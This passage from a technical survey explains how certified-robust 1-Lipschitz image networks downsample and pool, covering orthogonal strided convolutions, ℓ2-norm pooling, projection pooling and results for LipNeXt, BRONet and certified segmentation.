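Li and colleagues replace both pooling and strides with what they call invertible downsampling. Like flattening, it only permutes the values, so it preserves the length of every input and gradient and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every ℓp norm.

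Rescaled averaging is a rearrangement followed by a fixed sum of the four new channels, each weighted by 1/2. A convolution placed after the rearrangement can learn the weights instead. If that convolution has orthonormal rows and fewer output channels than input channels, it still discards some directions, but which ones it discards is learned during training.

Rearranging an image with stride s gives the next convolution s² times as many input channels and therefore s² times as many parameters. Methods that make a matrix orthogonal take time that grows with the cube of the number of channels, so Boissin and colleagues put the slowdown of orthogonalisation at s⁶, which is a factor of 64 for a stride of 2.

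### Averaging within one channel

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves a limit on single-channel convolutions that move one pixel at a time and use circular padding, meaning that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so the extra channels cannot be avoided by using a filter of this kind to blend neighbouring pixels while preserving length.

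The 3×3 mean with stride 1 shrinks some changes to an image more than others. It leaves a uniform brightening unchanged but reduces a checkerboard of +1 and −1 to a ninth of its strength, because each window holds five pixels of one sign and four of the other. Multiplying the output by 9 would restore the checkerboard but would also make the uniform brightening nine times as large.

The proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. A circular convolution multiplies each wave by a number, so it preserves length only if all these numbers have absolute value 1. The squares of the kernel's entries must then add up to 1, and the entries themselves must add up to 1 or −1. Hu and colleagues conclude from these two facts that only one entry can be non-zero, but this step is a mistake. The 2×2 kernel with entries 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 satisfies both conditions and preserves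 the length of every 2×2 image.

The theorem is nevertheless true for any image at least 2k − 1 pixels high and wide (5×5 for a 3×3 kernel). To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it has at least two non-zero entries, a copy can be shifted so that its first non-zero entry, reading row by row, lies on the last non-zero entry of the original. No other non-zero entries overlap, so the inner product of the kernel and its copy is not zero, and they are not perpendicular. The size condition ensures that the shifted copy doesn't wrap around and overlap the original a second time.

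So no single-channel average with stride 1 preserves length, whatever its weights. The theorem does not cover strided layers, and rescaled averaging can still have orthonormal rows when it skips most of the outputs that stride 1 would produce. The theorem also does not cover convolutions that mix several channels. LipNeXt uses one that rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and rotates back. Each step preserves length, yet every output can combine values from neighbouring pixels.

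Hu and colleagues varied the share of channels that the network shifts. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 53.6% with no shifts, 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, and 67.4% with all of them shifted. They suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where features were in the image. Filling the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around, which loses the values that a shift pushes off the edge, reduced the accuracy to 72.6%.

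### Shrinking and mixing in one convolution

A strided orthogonal convolution combines neighbouring pixels and shrinks the image in one learned step. Boissin and colleagues build one, called adaptive orthogonal convolution, from two existing kinds of kernel.

The first is BCOP, the construction that Li and colleagues used for their orthogonal convolutions. Its basic piece is a kernel two pixels wide. Let N be a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in some subspace and deletes the rest, so that I − N keeps exactly the part that N deletes. If xᵢ is the vector of channel values at pixel i, the kernel computes

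yᵢ = N xᵢ + (I − N) xᵢ₊₁.

The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of yᵢ is the sum of their squared lengths. With circular padding, each part of each pixel appears in exactly one output, so the total length doesn't change. This is equivalent to rotating the channels, shifting some by one pixel and rotating back, as LipNeXt does. Chaining horizontal and vertical pieces gives larger kernels, and an orthogonal matrix applied at every pixel sets the number of channels.

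BCOP works for any kernel size but has no general way to handle strides. The second method, RKO, reshapes the kernel into a matrix and makes that matrix orthogonal. By the result above, this gives an orthogonal convolution when the stride equals the kernel size. When windows overlap, guaranteeing a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires scaling the kernel down, and the resulting convolution is generally not orthogonal.

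Adaptive orthogonal convolution applies a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − s and then an RKO kernel of size s with stride s. Block convolution merges the two into a single kernel of size k that has the same effect as applying them in sequence. For example, two 2×2 kernels produce a 3×3 convolution with stride 2. The network then runs the merged kernel like any other convolution.

The number of channels between the two factors affects whether their combination is orthogonal. A layer that produces more values than it receives cannot have orthonormal rows, but it can have orthonormal columns and so preserve the length of every input. Combining two layers with orthonormal rows gives another such layer, and the same holds for orthonormal columns, but mixing the two kinds may give neither. Suppose the first layer turns a value x into the pair (x, 0), and the second keeps only the second entry of a pair.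 The first has orthonormal columns and the second has orthonormal rows, but together they output zero for every input. The combination is still 1-Lipschitz, so the certificate remains valid, but all information about the input is lost. Boissin and colleagues prove that setting the middle channel count to the larger of cᵢ and ⌊cₒ/s²⌋, where cᵢ and cₒ are the numbers of input and output channels, avoids such mixtures.

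The two factors of a strided convolution are much smaller than the kernel of a convolution that follows a rearrangement. For 64 channels in and out, a 3×3 kernel after a 2×2 rearrangement has 64 × 256 × 9 = 147,456 entries, while each factor of a strided 3×3 convolution has 16,384.

Rounding errors can push a supposedly orthogonal layer's constant above 1. Boissin and colleagues ran 1,442 tests of their code and required singular values to be correct to within 0.0001. One faster method of making matrices orthogonal, based on Cholesky decomposition, passed only when they relaxed the tolerance to 0.05. If twenty layers each had a constant of 1.05, the product of their constants would be 2.65.

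### What the experiments can separate

None of these papers reports a clean comparison, which would train one network several times, changing only the layer that shrinks the image and keeping the number of parameters fixed. The closest is an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, who rebuilt the larger CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues with strided orthogonal convolutions instead of rearrangement. They tested the full version with two factors and a simplified version that drops one factor wherever the other alone makes the layer orthogonal.

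| Network | How it shrinks the image | Accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rearrangement, then convolution | 72.2 | 58.26 |
| Same layout | Strided convolution, simplified | 62.3 | 49.18 |
| Same layout | Strided convolution, two factors | 71.8 | 58.25 |
| Wider and deeper | Strided convolution, simplified | 74.0 | 64.33 |

The simplified version lost nine points of certified robust accuracy, and restoring the second factor recovered them. Boissin and colleagues attribute the loss to the number of parameters, since 84% of this network's convolutional parameters are in its strided layers. Rearrangement also makes the next convolution cover a larger area of the image, so the two methods differ in more than their number of parameters. Still, the two-factor version matched rearrangement with much smaller kernels, which suggests that the number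 of parameters in the shrinking layers matters more than the choice between the two methods.

Strided convolutions are also faster to train. In a 34-layer residual network with batches of 512 images, the simplified version took 1.13 times as long per batch as an ordinary convolution, and the two-factor version took 1.21 times as long. The original BCOP code took 2.03 times as long, though part of that difference comes from more efficient code for the same mathematics.

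There is less evidence on average pooling. One CIFAR-10 network that Boissin and colleagues trained for accuracy alone ends by averaging 16×16 feature maps. It reached 91.5% accuracy, but its certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was zero. Their formula for the radius uses L = 1, so unless the code rescaled the average, the reported radii are sixteen times too small. The averaging doesn't fully explain the zero, because the wider and deeper network in the table, which has no global pooling, also had zero certified robust accuracy when trained for accuracy alone.

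When trained for robustness instead, the averaging network reached 71% accuracy and 47% certified robust accuracy, compared with 74.0% and 64.33% for the network without averaging. This gap is consistent with averaging weakening the certificate, but it is weak evidence about the pooling layer because the two networks also differ in their blocks, padding and size.

### Shrinking and enlarging in segmentation networks

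Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a network that shrinks the image has to enlarge it again. Copying each pixel into a 2×2 block doubles the height and width, but it also doubles all distances because every value appears four times. A network that does this three times has a Lipschitz bound of 8 from these layers alone. Dividing the copies by 2 gives a layer with orthonormal columns, which preserves distances. Its matrix is the transpose of the matrix for rescaled 2×2 averaging.

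Transposing a strided orthogonal convolution gives a learned version of this. The orthonormal rows become orthonormal columns, so the transposed convolution enlarges the image and preserves its norm exactly. Boissin and colleagues describe their method as the first to support this kind of enlarging, since networks that imitate strides by rearrangement have no strided kernel to transpose.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built certified segmentation networks with Orthogonium, a library of orthogonal convolutions, and DEEL-LIP, an older library of Lipschitz layers. Their design follows DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network. The first stages shrink the image, parallel convolutions then cover areas of different sizes around each point, and the last stages restore the original size. In the text, they do not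 name the layers that resize the image, though Orthogonium supplies strided orthogonal convolutions for shrinking and transposed ones for enlarging. Where N branches meet, the network divides their outputs by √N if it concatenates them and by N if it adds them, which keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1.

The certificate has to cover about a million predictions at once. Treating each pixel's radius separately would be too pessimistic, because an attacker must use the same perturbation for all the pixels. Massena and colleagues use the fact that the whole output, treated as one vector, moves by at most L times the size of the perturbation. Each pixel's prediction depends on a separate part of that vector, so the squared radii of the pixels an attacker changes add up. To find how many predictions an attack of size ε could change, they sort the pixels by radius and count from the smallest until the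 sum of squares exceeds ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change at most 100 of them.

They tested the method on 1024×1024-pixel images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and compared it with SegCertify, which uses randomised smoothing. That technique runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The table shows the share of pixels that each method guarantees to be correct under attack.

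| Method | Network runs per image | Attack size 0.1 | Attack size 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | 77.34% |
| SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 38.91% |
| SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | – |
| SegCertify | 120 | – | 84.84% |

The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image, and SegCertify took about a minute. With enough runs, SegCertify gave the better guarantee, but it used an unconstrained network. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, on smaller photographs of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to do better.

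The constraint also lowers accuracy. When trained for accuracy alone, the Lipschitz network labelled 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.41% for an unconstrained network of the same design. The difference was larger on mean intersection over union, where the Lipschitz network scored 51.80 and the unconstrained network 64.55. This metric divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over classes.

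The attacks in the table are very small for images of this size. An attack of size 0.1, spread evenly over pixels and colours, changes each value by about 0.014 on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee is also much weaker for objects that cover few pixels, because a small attack can change most of them. For people in the street scenes, the intersection over union was 47.37 without an attack, but the guaranteed value at size 0.1 was 3.83. A real attack might do less damage, because the calculation allows for every change in the output within the permitted length, including changes that no input could produce.

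## Pooling by the Euclidean norm

ℓ2-norm pooling replaces each window of an image with the square root of the sum of its squared values, so a window holding 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. When the windows don't overlap, the layer is 1-Lipschitz and gradient norm preserving. Max pooling and rescaled averaging have both properties too, but ℓ2-norm pooling also preserves the length of the signal: the pooled image, read as one long vector, is exactly as long as the original.

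### Why it never magnifies a distance

Let x and y be two possible contents of one window. By the triangle inequality,

‖x‖ = ‖y + (x − y)‖ ≤ ‖y‖ + ‖x − y‖,

so ‖x‖ exceeds ‖y‖ by at most ‖x − y‖. Swapping x and y gives the same limit in the other direction. The result, known as the reverse triangle inequality, is

| ‖x‖ − ‖y‖ | ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Each output is therefore a 1-Lipschitz function of its window, and when m = 1 the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz by the sharing-count rule. The constant is exactly 1, because doubling every value in a window changes the output by the same distance as the input.

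This holds only for ℓ2 distances. Raising every value in a k × k window from 0 to t raises its norm from 0 to kt, so the layer's Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ is k.

Published formulas differ by a factor that changes the Lipschitz constant. PyTorch's *LPPool2d* layer computes the pth root of the sum of pth powers. This gives ℓ2-norm pooling for p = 2, the plain sum for p = 1, and max pooling for p = ∞ (the last two only for non-negative values). Serrurier and colleagues instead give a formula that takes the mean of the powers before the root. With p = 2 and a k×k window, this divides the norm by k. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1/k, the same as average pooling, and its output must likewise be multiplied by k.

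### The gradient, and the point where it fails

The derivative of ‖x‖ with respect to xᵢ is xᵢ/‖x‖, so the gradient is the window divided by its length and always has length 1. For the window (3, 4, 0, 0), the gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Each row of the layer's Jacobian holds one such vector in the positions of its window and zeros elsewhere. As in max pooling, the rows for non-overlapping windows are perpendicular, so the layer is gradient norm preserving.

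A gradient of length 1 can make a certificate exact. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of the score ‖x‖ − 3 to separate windows with a norm below 3 from those with a norm above 3. The score is 1-Lipschitz, so its absolute value is a certified radius. For the window (2, 2, 2, 2) the score is 1, and the nearest point on the boundary, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), is also at distance 1. The two are equal because the norm is the distance from the window to the origin.

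The gradient of the norm, x/‖x‖, is undefined when every value in the window is zero, because the norm has a sharp point there, like the absolute value function at zero. The Lipschitz bound still holds at that point because its proof uses no derivatives, so the certificate remains valid, but training can fail. A program usually computes the gradient by multiplying the derivative of the square root (infinite at zero) by the derivative of the sum of squares (zero), and the product is NaN (not a number). One such value can spread through the whole network in a single update.

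Libraries handle the undefined gradient at zero in two ways. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.lp_pool2d* sets the gradient to zero when the sum of powers is zero. DEEL, a research project that maintains libraries of Lipschitz layers, computes the square root exactly but adds a small number ε, 10⁻⁶ by default, to its input when computing the derivative. The gradient becomes x/√(‖x‖² + ε), which is zero for an all-zero window and shorter than the correct length of 1 when the norm is small. Its length is 0.995 at a norm of 0.01 and 0.71 at a norm of 0.001.

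Neither fix changes the layer's output, so neither affects the certificate. With both, an all-zero window gets no training signal from this layer. This could matter after ReLU, which can set every value in a window to zero. GroupSort only reorders values and doesn't create all-zero windows.

### Four layers on two patches

The patches (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4, and the distance between them is also 4. The table shows what each pooling layer returns.

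| Layer | Output for (2, 2, 2, 2) | Output for (4, 0, 0, 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average pooling | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled average | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2-norm pooling | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Max pooling returns the full length of the isolated peak but half that of the flat patch. The rescaled average does the reverse. Only ℓ2-norm pooling returns the full length, 4, for both, so it is the only one of the four that gives them the same output. A layer can therefore preserve the length of every input without preserving the distance between two inputs. The two properties are equivalent for a linear layer, but ℓ2-norm pooling is not linear.

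At the flat patch, the gradient of ℓ2-norm pooling is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the same as that of the rescaled average. At the peak, it is (1, 0, 0, 0), the same as that of max pooling. For small changes to the input, the layer therefore acts like an average where the values in the window are about equal and like a maximum where one value dominates.

### What the norm discards

The output depends on the sizes of the values in a window but not on their signs or positions. The windows (5, 5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5, −5) are 20 apart, but both have norm 10. The window (5, −5, 5, −5) also has norm 10, although its rescaled average is 0. The norm therefore preserves the strength of a fine texture that averaging removes, but it cannot distinguish that texture from uniform brightness.

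A network can recover the signs by adding a constant before pooling. If a convolution's bias adds 100 to every value, the norms of the three windows above become 210, 190 and about 200.25. Subtracting 200 leaves 10, −10 and 0.25, which is close to the rescaled averages of 10, −10 and 0. In general, as the added constant c grows, the norm of a k×k window approaches kc plus its rescaled average. Since the bias is learned, training can move each channel anywhere between taking the norm and taking the rescaled average, without changing the Lipschitz constant.

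### Why overlap spoils it

With overlapping windows, the layer's Lipschitz constant rises to √m, as it does for max pooling. An overlapping max pool magnifies distances by √m only around certain images, but ℓ2-norm pooling does so around every image that isn't blank, provided that each pixel belongs to m windows. Each pixel's square is then counted m times in the sum of the squared outputs, so the output is √m times as long as the image. Brightening the image by 1% lengthens both by 1%, so the output moves √m times as far as the image.

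Dividing the output by √m brings the constant back to 1, but the layer still doesn't preserve the gradient norm. For example, suppose three pixels in a row have values 0, 1, 0, and two windows cover the left pair and the right pair. Before scaling, both outputs are 1 and both have the gradient (0, 1, 0). The middle pixel then receives a gradient of 2 if the next layer passes back (1, 1), but if it passes back (1, −1), the two contributions cancel, whatever the scaling.

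DEEL's pooling layers avoid the problem by raising an error unless the stride equals the window size. PyTorch's layer accepts any stride, so designers who use it have to count the overlap themselves.

### From the DEEL libraries to LipNeXt

Serrurier and colleagues built the layer into DEEL-LIP, their TensorFlow library, and called it a "norm-preserving average pooling". They took it from a 2010 analysis of pooling by Boureau, Ponce and LeCun. DEEL also offers it in TorchLip, the PyTorch counterpart that Lébé and colleagues used for their object detector. Both libraries have a second version that takes the norm of each channel over the whole image.

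Early experiments did not isolate the effect of ℓ2-norm pooling. Serrurier and colleagues trained networks with 15 convolutions and five pooling layers to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Of two networks with orthonormalised weights and the same kind of loss, the one with GroupSort and ℓ2-norm pooling reached 94.51% accuracy, while the one with ReLU and max pooling failed to converge. ReLU is the more likely cause, because max pooling over separate windows also preserves the gradient's norm. DEEL's *Example and usage* lists max pooling and scaled average pooling as neither norm preserving nor gradient norm preserving. This is correct for the norm of the signal, as the two patches above show, but incorrect for the norm of the gradient when windows are separate.

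LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses ℓ2-norm pooling once, at the end. After the last block, it computes for each channel c

√( Σ_h Σ_w X²_{h,w,c} ),

where h and w run over all rows and columns. Each channel has a single window, so m = 1 and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

The rest of the network is a chain of identical blocks. Each block adds a learned value to every position, then mixes neighbouring pixels by rotating and shifting channels as described above. It then multiplies the channels by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. An absolute value is ℓ2-norm pooling with a window of one value, so it also preserves the gradient's length. The learned position values let the network use location before the final pooling removes it.

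Most earlier methods train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), which is always orthogonal. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

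Hu and colleagues say they use the pooling layer because this method needs square matrices. They took LipNeXt's overall layout from LiResNet, a residual network that Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. The pooling layer replaces a more elaborate learned stage between LiResNet's main blocks and its classifier.

### How accurate LipNeXt is

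The table compares LipNeXt with LiResNet and with BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network that Lai and colleagues published in 2025. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Generated images" means training also used pictures from a diffusion model. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy, in percent, at radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 108/255 (about 0.42).

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
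|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 40.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 |

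On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the largest LipNeXt scores about 23 points higher than Li and colleagues' network from 2019. At similar sizes and without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 points at 108/255. An older network with almost-orthogonal layers certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at 108/255, more than LipNeXt does, though its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

Generated images make a bigger difference than the choice between these architectures. They add 7.7 points to BRONet at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters without generated images lowered its result at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset, but doubling them from 256 to 512 million with generated images raised every score.

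Lipschitz certification has long been weak on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The accuracy column is for the networks trained for 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 14.2 |
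| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 22.4 |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is large, but it is measured only against a LiResNet about forty times smaller. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, and by only 0.5 points when BRONet alone does. Using generated images for LipNeXt too might widen that gap again, but nobody has reported ImageNet results for this.

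The stronger evidence for LipNeXt is that it keeps improving as it grows, while its running time stays manageable. The one-billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the far smaller BRONet. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 32 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 added only 0.6 points.

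Part of the speed comes from training in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Certificates assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples in which rounding errors invalidate certificates from a formally verified program. The paper proposes a certifier that accounts for rounding, but it covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it does not apply to LipNeXt. Training in low precision is harmless in itself, but the certified figures depend on how precisely the finished network computes its scores and how close to orthogonal its stored matrices are.

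### How much of this is due to the pooling

The experiments do not show how much the choice of final pooling layer matters. In their appendix, Hu and colleagues test the optimiser, the shifts, the padding with its position values, and the activation, but never replace that layer. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the full 256-million-parameter network scores 73.2%. Leaving out the periodic return to exact orthogonality gives 72.3%, and replacing the activation with GroupSort on pairs gives 72.7%. The pooling layer could matter as little as the activation or considerably more.

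Theory doesn't settle the question either. A rescaled average over the whole channel, or a single maximum over it, would also be 1-Lipschitz and gradient norm preserving, and neither needs a non-square matrix. The three differ in the information they keep. The norm ignores the signs of its inputs, but this should matter little in LipNeXt, because three quarters of the channels have just passed through an absolute value and contain no negative numbers. In those channels the norm is also at least as large as the rescaled average and the maximum, though larger outputs do not by themselves mean larger margins between classes. Training the 64-million-parameter version once with each layer would test which works best and take fairly little compute.

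## Pooling by the distance to a manifold

The Euclidean norm of a window is its distance to one fixed point, the origin. In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi (2022) replaced the origin with a manifold (a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions) whose shape the network can learn. Their layer, projection pooling, treats a group of n values as a point in n-dimensional space and outputs its distance to the manifold. This distance is 1-Lipschitz whatever the manifold's shape, so training can change the shape without invalidating the certificate. In the published experiments, however, projection pooling brought little or no gain over taking a maximum.

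### Why a distance never magnifies a distance

Let M be any nonempty closed set of points, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of M. ("Closed" means that the set includes its own edge, which guarantees that a nearest point exists.) Take two inputs x and y, and let q be the point of M nearest to y. Since q also belongs to M, x is at least as far from q as from its own nearest point. The triangle inequality then gives

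d(x) ≤ ‖x − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − q‖ = ‖x − y‖ + d(y).

So d(x) exceeds d(y) by at most ‖x − y‖, and swapping x and y gives the same bound on d(y) − d(x). If M contains only the origin, this is the reverse triangle inequality used for ℓ2-norm pooling.

Singla and Feizi state the theorem for manifolds, but the proof doesn't rely on smoothness or dimension, so M can have corners or consist of scattered points. The triangle inequality also holds in every norm, so the distance to M measured in ℓ∞ is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞.

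If x lies outside M and has a single nearest point p, the gradient of the distance is (x − p)/‖x − p‖, a unit vector pointing away from p. When each input value belongs to only one group, the rows of the layer's Jacobian don't overlap, so the layer preserves the gradient norm. The gradient is undefined at points equally close to two parts of M. M should be thin, like a curve or a surface, because the distance is zero everywhere inside a solid set and the layer passes back no gradient there.

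### Telling the two sides apart

The ordinary distance to M does not show which side of M a point lies on. If M is the horizontal axis of a plane, the points (3, 2) and (3, −2) are both at distance 2, but their signed distances are 2 and −2.

A signed distance requires M to divide the space into two regions, so that every path from one to the other meets M, as a circle or an infinite line does. The signed distance is then 1-Lipschitz too. If x and y lie on the same side, their signs agree and the theorem above applies. If they lie on opposite sides, the segment between them meets M at some point p. Then d(x) ≤ ‖x − p‖ and d(y) ≤ ‖y − p‖, and these lengths add up to ‖x − y‖ because p is on the segment. The signed distances have opposite signs, so they differ by d(x) + d(y), which is at most ‖x − y‖.

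If M does not divide the space into two sides, adding a sign to the distance breaks the Lipschitz guarantee. For example, suppose M is the half-line running right from the origin, with points above the horizontal axis counted as positive and points below it as negative. The points (−3, 0.01) and (−3, −0.01) are only 0.02 apart, but their signed distances are about 3 and −3. As the points move closer together, the ratio of the difference in signed distance to the distance between them grows without bound, so this function has no finite Lipschitz constant. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which trains 1-Lipschitz networks to approximate the distance to a shape, likewise uses an unsigned distance for open curves and surfaces.

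Some familiar layers compute signed distances. If the boundary is flat, with a perpendicular vector w of length 1, the signed distance is w·x + b, an ordinary linear unit. The rescaled average is the signed distance to the set of all windows whose values add up to zero.

Signed distances may also be preferable to other functions because, among all 1-Lipschitz functions with the same zero set, they have the largest absolute value at every point. A 1-Lipschitz function that is zero on M cannot exceed |d(x)| in absolute value at x, because it is zero at the point of M nearest to x, which is a distance |d(x)| away. Brau and colleagues use the same argument to motivate signed distance classifiers. The argument is weaker for a layer deep inside a network, where a larger output does not necessarily lead to a larger margin between classes.

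### The distance, not the nearest point

The name "projection pooling" can mislead because the layer outputs the distance from x to a set, while in geometry the projection of x onto a set is the nearest point in it. A layer that output the nearest point would satisfy a Lipschitz bound for some sets but not for others.

It is safe for closed convex sets, which contain the whole segment between any two of their points. Let p and q be the points of such a set nearest to x and y. Moving from p towards q stays inside the set, so it cannot bring us closer to x. This means that (x − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0, and by the same reasoning (y − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

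‖p − q‖² ≤ (x − y)·(p − q) ≤ ‖x − y‖ ‖p − q‖,

so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖, and the nearest-point map is 1-Lipschitz.

For other sets, a small change in the input can move the nearest point a long way. If M consists of the numbers −1 and 1, changing the input from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the nearest point from 1 to −1. The distance to M is 0.99 for both inputs.

*LipSim* (2023), which presents a certified measure of how similar two images look, does use a nearest point. The network's last step projects a feature vector onto the ball of radius 1. This step is 1-Lipschitz because the ball is convex. The certificate also requires the projected vector to have length exactly 1. This happens only if the vector had length at least 1 before the projection, so the network first adds a constant vector to lengthen it. Dividing each vector by its length would instead project it onto the sphere (the surface of the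 ball), which is not convex. This would send (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), multiplying the distance between them by 100.

### Where the layer sits in LipConvnet

Singla and Feizi tested projection pooling in LipConvnet, a family of networks built from orthogonal convolutions. LipConvnet-n has n + 1 convolutions, where n is a multiple of 5. The first convolution turns a 32×32 colour image into 32 channels. Five blocks follow, each of which halves the height and width and doubles the number of channels, until 1,024 single values remain for the last layer. A block that receives q channels of r×r pixels has four steps:

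1. It applies n/5 − 1 orthogonal convolutions, each followed by MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts pairs.
2. Rearrangement turns the q channels into 4q channels of half the height and width.
3. Another orthogonal convolution mixes these channels without changing their number.
4. The pool splits the channels into two halves of 2q each and combines each channel in the first half with its counterpart in the second, pixel by pixel.

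Only the rearrangement therefore reduces the spatial size, and the pool just reduces the number of channels. Each value belongs to one pair, so the sharing count is 1 and there is no overlap factor. Each pool halves the number of values, so the five pools together reduce 32,768 values to 1,024.

The fourth step usually keeps the larger value of each pair or drops half the channels. Singla and Feizi object that the maximum is not expressive enough. If both values equal t, their norm is about 1.41t but their maximum is t, so the gap grows without limit as t grows. The objection is weaker in relative terms, because the norm of two positive values is at most √2 times their maximum.

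The convolutions are another possible source of error in the certificate. LipConvnet uses skew orthogonal convolutions, which compute the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution from the first terms of its power series. Truncating the series can leave a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. At test time, Singla and Feizi use 15 terms, estimate each convolution's constant by power iteration, and divide the certified radius by the product of these estimates. Power iteration can underestimate a constant, so this correction reduces the error but does not strictly rule it out.

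### Two rays and one angle

For their experiments, Singla and Feizi chose a boundary made of two rays from the origin of a plane, at angles θ and −θ to the horizontal axis. The rays enclose a wedge that opens to the right, and θ is a learnable parameter.

Take a point at distance R from the origin, in a direction α between −π and π. Its signed distance to the rays, negative inside the wedge, is

- R sin(α − θ), if 0 ≤ α ≤ θ + π/2;
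- −R sin(α + θ), if 0 < −α ≤ θ + π/2;
- R, otherwise.

The nearest point lies on the upper ray in the first case and on the lower ray in the second. The third case covers points behind the tip of the wedge, for which the tip is nearest. In ordinary coordinates (x, y), the first two cases share the formula |y| cos θ − x sin θ, and the third is √(x² + y²). The gradient has length 1 in all three cases.

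The table shows the output for three points at three settings of θ.

| Point (x, y) | θ = 0 | θ = π/4 | θ = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.71 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | −0.71 | −2 |
| (−12, 5) | 13 | 13 | 12 |

At θ = 0, the two rays coincide. The wedge has no inside, and the output is the ordinary distance to a half-line.

At θ = π/2, the rays form the vertical axis. No points lie behind the tip, and the output is −x everywhere. The second value of the pair has no effect, so the layer keeps half the channels and flips their signs. Projection pooling thus includes one of the two usual choices as a special case.

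The setting θ = π/4 is close to the other usual choice, the maximum. To see this, rotate the plane by 45° and flip the signs of both coordinates, so that the rays lie along the negative halves of the new axes:

u = (y − x)/√2, v = −(x + y)/√2.

The signed distance is now max(u, v) unless u and v are both positive, in which case it is √(u² + v²).

| Point (u, v) | Maximum | Projection pooling, θ = π/4 |
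|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4 | 5 |
| (3, −4) | 3 | 3 |
| (−3, −4) | −3 | −3 |

The network can learn the rotation by itself, because an orthogonal convolution followed by a rotation of channel pairs is still an orthogonal convolution. At this setting, projection pooling therefore differs from max pooling only in one quarter of the plane, by a factor of at most √2.

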